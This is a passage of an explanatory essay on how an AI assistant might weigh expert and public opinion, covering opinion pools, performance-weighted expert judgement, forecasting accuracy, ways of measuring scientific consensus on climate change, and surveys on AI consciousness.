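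Correlated errors make an average of many people's numerical estimates less informative. If every pair of people has errors with correlation *r*, averaging *n* people's estimates is as informative as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 101 estimates are worth about 9 independent ones, and no number of estimates is worth more than 10. An assistant that treated every survey respondent as independent would greatly overestimate how much evidence it had.

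### Linear and logarithmic opinion pools

*Opinion pools* combine people's probabilities into one, keeping information about how sure people are that a vote would discard. Readers would do this badly if an assistant just listed several people's probabilities and left the combining to them. According to research reviewed in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people given several opinions prefer to pick one, which rarely beats averaging them, and they give too much weight to their own first estimate.

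Suppose the experts assign a probability of 0.90 to the claim that the pesticide kills bees, and the public assigns 0.40. These figures now measure confidence, not the share of people who say yes. A developer gives the experts a weight of 0.8 and the public 0.2.

The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the probabilities. *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the idea back to at least 1961. Here it gives

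0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80

The *logarithmic pool* is a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds. In practice this means turning each probability into odds, raising the odds to the power of the weight, and multiplying. The experts' odds are 9 to 1 and the public's are 2 to 3, so the pooled odds are

9^0.8 × (2/3)^0.2 ≈ 5.35

which is a probability of about 0.84.

The two pools differ most when someone is nearly certain. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert puts the probability of an outcome at 99.9 percent and another puts it at 50 percent. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 75 percent and the logarithmic pool is about 97 percent. If both experts are calibrated, the higher figure makes more sense, because the first expert must have very strong evidence and the second has no evidence either way.

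The logarithmic pool can also combine partial knowledge. Suppose a hive died of pesticide, mites or a virus. One specialist gives mites a probability of 0.04 percent and splits the rest equally between the other two causes. Another does the same for the virus. Together they have good reason to blame the pesticide, and the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6 percent, while the linear pool gives it 49.98 percent, the same as each specialist did. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the same point with a monster hiding under one of three beds.

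That sensitivity is a weakness when a confident person has no good reason for confidence. If the public's probability in the bee example were 0.0001 instead of 0.40, the logarithmic pool would fall to about 0.48, while the linear pool would still be 0.72. A probability of exactly zero from any member makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the others believe. The logarithmic pool therefore suits a panel of calibrated specialists much better than a survey of the public, where some people will always say they are completely sure.

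Both pools also average evidence when they should add it up. If two advisers start from even odds and each reaches 80 percent on independent evidence, together they justify about 94 percent, but either pool returns 80. This is a general problem for the linear pool. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan showed that averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an uncalibrated one, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the average is underconfident by an amount that grows with the disagreement among the forecasts.

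Statisticians correct for this underconfidence by pushing the average away from the middle, by an amount fitted to past results. The correction isn't always needed. *Forecast combinations* notes that the calibration of a linear pool, or weighted average, also depends on how many forecasts go into it and how overconfident they are, so overconfident forecasts can partly cancel the pool's underconfidence. To find out which effect is larger, a developer needs past questions with known answers. An average also hides disagreement, since a panel split evenly between 10 and 90 percent has the same average as one that unanimously says 50.

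### When a mix is more accurate than the experts

The *Brier score* is a common way to grade probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A confident right answer scores close to 0, a confident wrong answer scores close to 1, and an answer of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

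If the experts are calibrated, claims like the one about bees are true 90 percent of the time, which gives the following expected scores.

| Stated probability | Calculation | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (experts) | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² | 0.09 |
| 0.80 (linear pool) | 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² | 0.10 |
| 0.40 (public) | 0.9 × 0.6² + 0.1 × 0.4² | 0.34 |

In general, if such claims are true with probability *q* and the assistant states *s*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*s* − *q*)². The first term is unavoidable uncertainty. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and because it is squared, small errors add little. Mixing a little public opinion into a good expert forecast therefore worsens the score only slightly, while replacing the forecast with public opinion nearly quadruples it.

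The calculation assumes that the public's doubt carries no information of its own. But a claim that experts believe and the public rejects might be less likely to be true than one that both believe. If claims to which experts give 0.90 and the public gives 0.40 prove true less than 85 percent of the time, the mixed estimate of 0.80 is closer to that frequency than the experts' estimate and scores better.

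A developer could find the best weight from past questions. Let *E* be the experts' probability, *P* the public's, and *Y* the outcome. The weight on the public that minimises the average Brier score is

average of (*P* − *E*)(*Y* − *E*) ÷ average of (*P* − *E*)²

The numerator is positive if outcomes tend to fall on the public's side of the experts' forecast. If the experts are calibrated and the public knows nothing that the experts don't, the numerator and the best weight are both zero. If claims like the one about bees prove true 80 percent of the time, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the denominator is 0.25, and the best weight is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

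A mix is therefore more accurate than the experts alone either when the experts are overconfident and the public happens to make the combined figure less extreme, or when the public has information the experts lack. Overconfidence isn't a good reason to consult the public, because a developer could make the experts' figure less extreme directly. Mixing would also make the overconfidence worse on questions where the public is surer than the experts. The Cumbrian sheep farmers did have information the experts lacked, but giving weight to national opinion would not have captured it.

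Adding a less accurate source to a more accurate one can improve the combined estimate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Combining its forecasts with the market's was still more accurate than using the market alone, because the system's errors were partly different. Whether adding public opinion to expert opinion has the same effect depends on the subject, and only a comparison on questions whose answers are known can show it.

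### Weights that experts earn on test questions

The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 were arbitrary. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, known as the *classical model*, that sets weights by performance. Analysts use it when they need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt.

The analysts first ask each expert test questions from the expert's own field, whose answers are known or soon will be. The experts usually give a range for each answer, with a 5 percent chance that the true value lies below it and a 5 percent chance that it lies above. The analysts then calculate two scores, which Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* calls the calibration score and the information score. The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. On 20 questions, about 2 true values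 should fall outside an expert's ranges. If 10 do, the odds against that happening by bad luck are more than 100,000 to 1, and the expert's calibration score is close to zero. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can avoid being wrong by giving very wide ones. Together, the scores determine the expert's weight in a linear pool, which the analysts then apply to the questions they care about.

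The test questions matter because credentials do not guarantee good probabilities. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate across 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. An assistant that adopts a single expert's stated confidence will therefore often be overconfident or underconfident, even if the expert knows the subject well.

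Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in all but one. But this comparison used the same test questions to set the weights and to evaluate them, which favours performance weights.

*Cross-validation* is a fairer test. Analysts set the weights using some of the test questions, check how the weighted panel does on the rest, and repeat this with different splits. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* presents such a comparison for 62 studies, in which performance weights again scored higher. The score combines accuracy with informativeness, so a panel can also raise it by giving narrower ranges. Much of this evidence comes from Cooke, who has an interest in the method's success, but the test questions and answers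 are public and other researchers have reanalysed them.

A developer could extend the method to the public. Laypeople and entomologists would all give ranges for the results of past pesticide trials, and everyone's weight would depend on how well they did. A beekeeper without a degree could then outweigh a professor with poor judgement. This would avoid relying on titles, but it only works in fields with enough settled questions that resemble the open one.

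### Answers that are more popular than people expect

When only a minority knows the answer, a survey can sometimes reveal it without test questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) starts with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in that state. The minority who say no usually know that the capital is Harrisburg, but the majority outvotes them.

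Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues instead ask each person for their own answer and for a prediction of what share of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that gets a larger share of the votes than predicted, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

They explain the logic with two possible worlds. In a world where Philadelphia is the capital, 90 percent of people would say yes. In the actual world, 60 percent do. People don't know which world they live in, so on average they predict that between 60 and 90 percent will say yes. The actual share is below that prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is also correct. Those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree, while those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered.

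Prelec and colleagues prove that, for ideal respondents, this method always selects the answer best supported by the available evidence, and that no method using only votes and confidence can do so. In their demonstration, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The two questions produce identical votes and confidence, but the correct answer is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia.

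The surprisingly popular method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which gave the method little information. The method also helped with professionals' judgments. For an artwork worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of placing it above $30,000, and a majority did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts that shared knowledge once per voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of them voted for it.

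For the bee question, the method could get a useful answer from the public even if most people are misinformed. If 40 percent say that the pesticide kills bees, but people predicted on average that only 25 percent would say so, the surprisingly popular answer is yes, while an assistant that matched the majority would say no.

The method can also fail badly if people misjudge what others believe. Suppose 10 percent of a population think the Earth is flat, but people predict on average that only 3 percent do. The method would then choose "flat" because that answer is more popular than predicted. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people's predictions reflect how the answers would split in each possible world. Prelec and colleagues warn that the method will also go wrong if the evidence is misleading, and that on controversial topics respondents might give dishonest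 predictions to help their side. They suggest paying people in a way that rewards honesty. Ordinary opinion surveys rarely collect predictions, so an assistant could seldom apply the method to existing data.

### Crowds, generalist forecasters and specialists

Forecasting tournaments allow a direct comparison between groups because participants make their forecasts before anyone knows the answers. The US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as climate, nuclear weapons and AI. Others were *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

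The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of the participating groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A separate sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would rank near the bottom 3 percent of participants.

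The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But it did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

Experts and superforecasters had similar overall scores but made different mistakes. On four AI benchmarks, experts gave the progress that later occurred an average probability of 24.6 percent, while superforecasters gave it 9.7 percent. On climate technology, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, but were more accurate only where progress was fast. Their forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism about technology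 in their own fields as much as superior knowledge.

Later AI forecasts showed the same ordering. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months before October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts less. But the experts sometimes made the same large error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. It also seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that September, though formal validation could take several years. Independent errors would have cancelled out across a thousand guesses, but these researchers had all watched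 the same slower progress in earlier years.

Generalist crowds do better on elections and other events with plenty of precedents. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the company's own forecasters a better Brier score than the prediction market Polymarket (0.086 versus 0.101) on 16 US Senate races in November 2026, assuming the Democrat wins the still undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters gave Democrats higher chances than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three. A national swing moves many races at once, so these results amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. About a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms provide better evidence on crowds. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the crowds' probabilities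 generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

People on forecasting platforms choose their questions, follow the news and see their scores. Public opinion surveys have none of these features, so the success of forecasting platforms is a poor argument for basing answers on polls.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. A contest in summer 2026 avoided this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026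 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points, so adding the weaker systems made the combined forecast much worse.

### When experts and the public consult the same AI

Every method so far depends on people making different errors. If experts and the public take their beliefs from the same few AI systems, they will share more of their errors.

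The effect can be harmful even if the AI is more accurate than the people who consult it. Suppose 101 people are each right 60 percent of the time, and an AI system is right 90 percent of the time. Some of the people copy its answer and the rest decide independently.

| People who copy the AI | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
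| 30 | 69% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

Copying the AI makes each person who does it more accurate but makes the majority less accurate. Once 30 people copy it, the other 71 can rarely outvote its mistakes, and the majority is no more reliable than the AI alone. Copying is still worthwhile for an individual user, but it harms anyone who treats the majority's view as a separate check on the AI.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes how a crowd of many independent minds could become equivalent to only about three to five, the number of major AI models. This would happen only if people adopted the models' errors and the models shared those errors, since otherwise consulting different models would restore some variety.

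There is evidence that people adopt the errors. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from a model that researchers chose because it was usually wrong on them. These people were right 9 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people without AI. Some who would have answered correctly on their own gave wrong answers after asking the model. Paying for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16 percent. The experiment shows that many people fail to notice when an adviser is bad, which allows a shared error to spread. It doesn't show that AI usually makes people less accurate, because the researchers deliberately chose a bad model.

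It is less clear whether the models share their errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites "Nine judges, two effective votes", which is about panels of AI judges. By the formula for correlated errors, nine judges are worth two independent ones if the correlation between their errors is about 0.44. However, in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had models from three families discuss questions that included peer review and sports forecasts. Discussion reduced the group's error more than combining separate answers did, but groups of copies of one model gained nothing. Models from different developers therefore still seem to differ enough to correct some of each other's mistakes.

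*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that accuracy improves when human and AI judgements are formed independently and then combined. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before writing down their own may only repeat it, adding no new information. People's views could also become less varied without direct copying. Grimmett reports for the University of Southern California that researchers there argued in March 2026 that chatbots are making people's writing and reasoning more alike, and urged developers to train models on more varied material.

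The main danger for a developer choosing a target probability is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an assistant tells both entomologists and the public that the pesticide is harmless to bees, and many of them believe it. A later survey finds that the two groups agree, and the developer trains the next model to give the same answer with high confidence. Much of that agreement just repeats the first model's answer, so the two groups aren't independent sources of support. Surveys could reduce this risk by asking people whether they had consulted an AI system and by recording experts' views before they consult one. New field trials would be a better check, because what people have read doesn't affect whether the bees survive.

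## How expert consensus is identified and measured

An assistant can follow the experts only if someone has found out what they believe. Researchers do this by counting published papers, surveying scientists, or bringing specialists together to write a joint statement. Much of this work concerns human-caused climate change, so readers can compare the methods on a single question.

### Counting published papers

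The historian of science Naomi Oreskes published an early count in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004). She read 928 abstracts of journal papers published between 1993 and 2003. Three quarters accepted that human activity was causing most of the recent warming, openly or by implication, for instance by proposing ways to cut emissions. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, so none of the 928 rejected it.

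Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) did the same on a larger scale in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. Their 24 raters were volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate-change denial. At least two of them rated each of 11,944 abstracts. The raters initially disagreed about a third of the abstracts. After a chance to revise their ratings, they still disagreed about 16 percent, and another person decided those. In the final tally, 3,896 abstracts endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 78 rejected it, 40 were uncertain and 7,930 took no position.

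The well-known figure of 97 percent excludes the 7,930 abstracts without a position. It comes from dividing the 3,896 endorsements by the 4,014 abstracts that remain. The endorsements make up 32.6 percent of all the abstracts.

*Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) later used a random sample of 3,000 of the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012. Removing papers that were not about climate left 2,718, of which 892 endorsed human-caused warming and 4 rejected it. The results of the three studies look very different depending on which total is used to calculate the percentage.

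| Study | Endorse, out of all papers | Endorse, out of papers with a position | Don't reject, out of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Cook and colleagues | 32.6% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Lynas and colleagues | 32.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Cook and colleagues defend leaving out papers that state no position by arguing that scientists rarely restate what everyone in their field accepts. They also asked authors to rate their own papers in full. Among the 2,142 papers rated this way, the share with no position fell from 62.5 percent, judging by the abstract, to 35.5 percent, judging by the full paper, and 97.2 percent of the papers with a position endorsed human-caused warming. Many papers therefore seemed to take no position only because the original raters read just the abstracts. Only about 14 percent of the authors they contacted took part, which weakens this check.

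Excluding papers that take no position would be misleading in a field where hardly anyone has studied the question. If 970 of 1,000 papers on a pesticide don't mention bees, 29 say it kills bees and one says it doesn't, the measured consensus is 97 percent, but it rests on only 30 papers. An assistant that quotes such a percentage should also give the number of papers behind it.

The economist Richard Tol (2014) disputed the ratings. He used the raters' corrections to estimate how many mistakes remained, and concluded that the true figure was about 91 percent. Cook and colleagues replied that his calculation required about 300 more papers rejecting human-caused warming, which nobody had found. Their arithmetic is right, because a figure of 91 percent with 3,896 endorsements needs almost 400 rejections, and the raters had found 78. The dispute was over six percentage points, and Tol agreed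 that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming.

Legates and colleagues (2013) raised a different criticism. They counted only abstracts that explicitly attributed most of the warming to humans, and accepted 41, or 0.3 percent of the total. This treats every paper that doesn't state the full claim as failing to support it, and by that standard hardly any accepted finding would have a consensus. But they also noticed that 2,910 of the 3,896 endorsements were only implicit, which matters because implicit endorsements may not be independent. An engineer who designs wind turbines to limit warming has accepted that emissions cause it, probably without testing the claim. In Goldman's terms, she may be repeating what others said. Counting only explicit statements leaves 986 endorsements and 24 rejections, or 97.6 percent endorsement, so the headline result holds, but with much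 less independent support than thousands of papers would suggest.

### Surveying scientists, and deciding which ones count

Surveying people directly makes silence less of a problem, but the researcher has to decide whom to ask. For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Doran and Zimmerman (2009) invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take part, and 3,146 did. One question was whether human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures.

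| Group | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Economic geologists, who study ores and fuels | 47% |
| US public, in a Gallup poll | 58% |
| Meteorologists | 64% |
| All Earth scientists who responded | 82% |
| Active climate specialists | 97% |

A developer who set out to follow "Earth scientists" could defend an answer anywhere between 47 and 97 percent, depending on which scientists were counted. The lowest figure came from economic geologists, who agreed less often than the public did even though they have doctorates in a neighbouring subject. Agreement was highest among specialists, defined as people who named climate science as their area and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Only 77 people met that definition, and 75 of them said yes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent because of chance alone. The word "significant" in the question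 is also loose enough that someone who thinks humans caused a fifth of the warming could say yes.

Myers and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same kind of population ten years later, in *Consensus Revisited*, and asked a stricter question: whether the Earth is warming *mostly* because of human activity. Of 2,780 respondents, 91 percent said yes. Agreement was 98.7 percent among the 153 whose climate expertise the researchers had confirmed independently, and 100 percent among those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019.

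This pattern may arise because people who know more about the evidence are more likely to accept what it shows, but people may also choose their field because of what they already believe. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 15 percent accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with more than 70 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Believers are more likely to take up that subject, so few people would conclude that the specialists had found evidence the others had missed. A similar selection effect explains why nearly all homeopaths think that homeopathy works.

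Publishing a lot on a subject is therefore not enough to make someone an expert on it. Neither Collins and Evans nor the surveys provide a general way to decide which fields count, but the surveys do allow a comparison with people who have the skills to check a field's work and no stake in it. Chemists, doctors and statisticians who examine homeopathy mostly reject it, while physicists, oceanographers and biologists who examine climate research mostly accept and use it. A developer could require this kind of outside support before relying on a field's own consensus, but would still have to judge which outsiders are competent.

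### Faster surveys, and surveys that record confidence

No one has run a survey like these on most scientific questions. In *Development of a Novel Methodology for Ascertaining Scientific Opinion and Extent of Agreement* (2024), the philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues tried to make surveys quick enough to repeat often. A coordinator at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed the scientists there, who spent about ten seconds reading one statement and choosing one of five answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists and 6,807 responded, a rate of 34 percent, which is high for an unsolicited survey of busy people.

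The statement was that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that COVID-19 is caused by a virus. A scientist might be sure about the virus but dislike the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", and a single answer can't distinguish doubt about the claim from dislike of its wording. A larger weakness is that the network reaches scientists of every kind, including geologists and others who are laypeople about viruses. Sorting the answers by specialism would make the method much more useful to an AI assistant, but a sample of thousands is only big enough to do this for large fields.

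The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school repeatedly surveys the same few dozen prominent economists. Each economist responds to a statement about policy or markets and rates their confidence from 1 to 10, and the Center publishes the answers under their names. In 2012, 81 percent of its US panel disagreed that rent control had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, while 2 percent agreed. The next year, 34 percent agreed and 32 percent disagreed that a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. An AI assistant could therefore accurately report a consensus among economists on the rent control question but not on the minimum wage question.

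The Center also reports results weighted by confidence, which can reverse a majority. If 24 economists agree with a statement at a confidence of 4, and 16 disagree at a confidence of 9, a plain count gives 60 percent agreement, but the weighted share is (24 × 4) / (24 × 4 + 16 × 9), or 40 percent. Weighting makes the result more accurate if the confident economists are the ones who have worked on the subject, and less accurate if they are just confident people. Unlike performance weights, which depend on how well experts answer test questions, stated confidence requires no evidence of accuracy. The panel members come mostly from a few elite universities, so they may share assumptions that economists elsewhere would dispute.

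### Panels that write a joint statement

Members of an expert panel examine the evidence together before reaching a verdict, which should make it better informed than a survey of what scientists already think. The largest example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research for the world's governments. For its 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 reviewer comments. Government delegates then approved the summary line by line. The summary describes human influence on global warming as "unequivocal", and the IPCC has fixed terms for less certain findings.

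Because everyone on a panel has to accept the text, it can leave out points on which members disagree. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists did not yet understand well enough to estimate. The report mentioned this exclusion, but the figures were easier to quote without it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* that climate scientists tend towards cautious estimates more generally. An AI assistant that repeats a panel's range should check what the range excludes.

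Consensus conferences work much faster. The US National Institutes of Health ran them from 1977 to 2013. A panel of people without a stake in the question listened to speakers for about two days and then drafted a statement, often overnight. In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), the philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that the conferences came too late, because specialists had usually settled the matter beforehand, so the conferences publicised agreement instead of producing it. If she is right, treating the conference statement and the earlier agreement as separate evidence would count the same evidence twice.

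In a *Delphi* study, experts answer questions anonymously and without meeting, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually two or three times. Anonymity keeps a famous expert from dominating the group. Dalkey and Helmer developed the method at the RAND Corporation and described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the final ones from 167 to 360.

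In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Their answers often converge, but this doesn't show that the final answers are closer to the truth, because agreement can grow without new evidence. If every expert moves halfway to the group's average after each round, then after three rounds the spread is an eighth of its original size, while the average hasn't changed. *An Evaluation of Delphi* (Woudenberg, 1991) concluded that the method is very good at producing consensus, but that the consensus comes largely from pressure to conform. Many Delphi studies also choose their own threshold for consensus, often around 75 percent agreement. First-round answers are a better measure of what experts think independently, and the reasons experts give for later changes are more informative than the final percentage.

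### When agreement is evidence of truth

Scientists can agree for reasons other than knowledge, such as a shared bias, funder or opponent. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) argues that outsiders should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gives three conditions under which it is.

Miller's first condition is *social calibration*, which means that the scientists mean the same thing by the claim and share basic standards of evidence. If one group of entomologists uses "kills bees" to mean deaths within two days of spraying, and another uses it to mean that colonies don't survive the winter, they agree only on the wording. The second condition is *apparent consilience of evidence*, where several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion. Laboratory tests, field trials and records of dead hives near sprayed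 farms could all be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Miller also requires *social diversity*, so that the people who agree differ in their interests, politics, employers and backgrounds.

Goldman's odds calculation shows why diversity matters. The ordinary expert in that example multiplied the odds that the pesticide kills bees by 4. A scientist at the pesticide's manufacturer would be reluctant to say that it kills bees, whether or not it does. If she would say so with probability 0.6 when it is true and 0.05 when it is false, her agreement multiplies the odds by 12. Agreement from ten more of her critics might add much less if they had all read the same report.

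Miller's conditions are hard for outsiders to apply. The Cumbrian forecasts might have met them, since only a soil specialist would have spotted the flaw. A field can also meet the first condition too easily, by not counting anyone who questions its assumptions as a member. Nor are the conditions necessary for truth, since a dozen similar people who study an obscure beetle may well be right about it. The conditions are most useful for identifying reasons to be suspicious of an agreement. If every study behind it used the same method or had the same sponsor, an assistant should say so.

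In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers proposes that a claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would call it an established scientific fact, without hedging, and if their community is large, international and diverse in its perspectives. In his view, laypeople don't need to assess the evidence themselves, because such a community would have found any flaw.

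Sampling error alone makes the 95 percent line hard to verify. In Doran and Zimmerman's survey, 75 out of 77 specialists agreed, but the true share could be as low as 91 percent. In Myers's survey, 151 out of 153 agreed, which puts the lower limit at about 95.4 percent, barely above the line. Neither survey asked whether the claim was an established fact. Whether a claim meets the threshold also depends on who counts as a relevant expert, which moved Doran and Zimmerman's figure by 50 points. The threshold is also hard to test against history because nobody surveyed nineteenth-century physicists in this way, so a defender can always say that a consensus later overturned had never reached 95 percent.

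A developer can use the idea without believing that any claim is permanently safe. When nearly all experts in a varied community agree on a claim, the assistant can state it plainly, as it would state that smoking causes lung cancer. When agreement is weaker, it should describe the disagreement. The difference between 94 and 96 percent agreement in a survey would not justify an abrupt switch from one approach to the other.

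### AI consciousness, a question without an owner

All of these methods assume that some field is responsible for the question, but it isn't obvious which field that is for AI consciousness. Engineers know how the systems work, neuroscientists study the one kind of system known to be conscious, and philosophers work on what the word means.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. They asked about *subjective experience*, the capacity to perceive and feel things from one's own point of view. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a certain date.

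| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Exists now (May 2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Other respondents instead named the year by which the probability would reach 50 percent. The median was 2050 in both groups, though this version did not let respondents answer "never", which may have made the dates too early. After combining the two versions, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' forecasts, although the public was significantly more likely to think it would never happen.

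For 2100, the average answers of the researchers and the public were less than 4 points apart, so the choice between public and expert belief appears to matter little here. Answers varied far more within each group, with a standard deviation of about 35 points. The statement "AI researchers give it 70 percent" therefore reports the median correctly but describes the researchers' views poorly, because it leaves out how much they disagree.

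The researchers' expertise also probably doesn't cover the question. They know better than most people what a system can do and how, as their other answers showed. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge or to write a complex book, but there was no ability on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. Still, someone can know that a system could write a book without feeling anything and not know whether a particular system feels something. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whose expertise matters for deciding, both groups rated technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and AI ethics researchers most highly. Those ratings are opinions about who the experts are, and both groups gave a median estimate of just 60 percent for the chance that people could tell whether an AI had subjective experience.

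In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 3 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 39 percent took that view of future systems. These figures are shares of respondents, while those from Dreksler and colleagues are probabilities, so the two can't be compared directly.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025 and found much more scepticism. About half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. The sample was small and was recruited through university email lists, social media and industry contacts. Practitioners were identified by their own descriptions, and those who rated their knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5 were removed. A strong rejection is also hard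 to interpret because the survey item combined thought with consciousness and current AI models with future ones.

An assistant could cite one survey to suggest that experts expect conscious AI this century and another to suggest that they dismiss it. Neither survey comes close to meeting Miller's conditions, because the respondents don't share a definition of consciousness or a test for it. There are also no settled cases against which to check their track records. An assistant asked whether an AI is conscious would do better to say that there is no accepted test, explain what would count as evidence under the main theories, and mention the surveys, with their dates, as evidence of opinion. The dates matter because the answers from May 2024 are about much weaker systems than those of late 2026.

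### Vaccines and autism, where an official agency left the consensus

On health questions, a developer might have the model follow an official agency instead of using surveys and paper counts. In the United States, that agency would usually be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page previously said that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025, the agency replaced it with a version that described the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" as "not an evidence-based claim".

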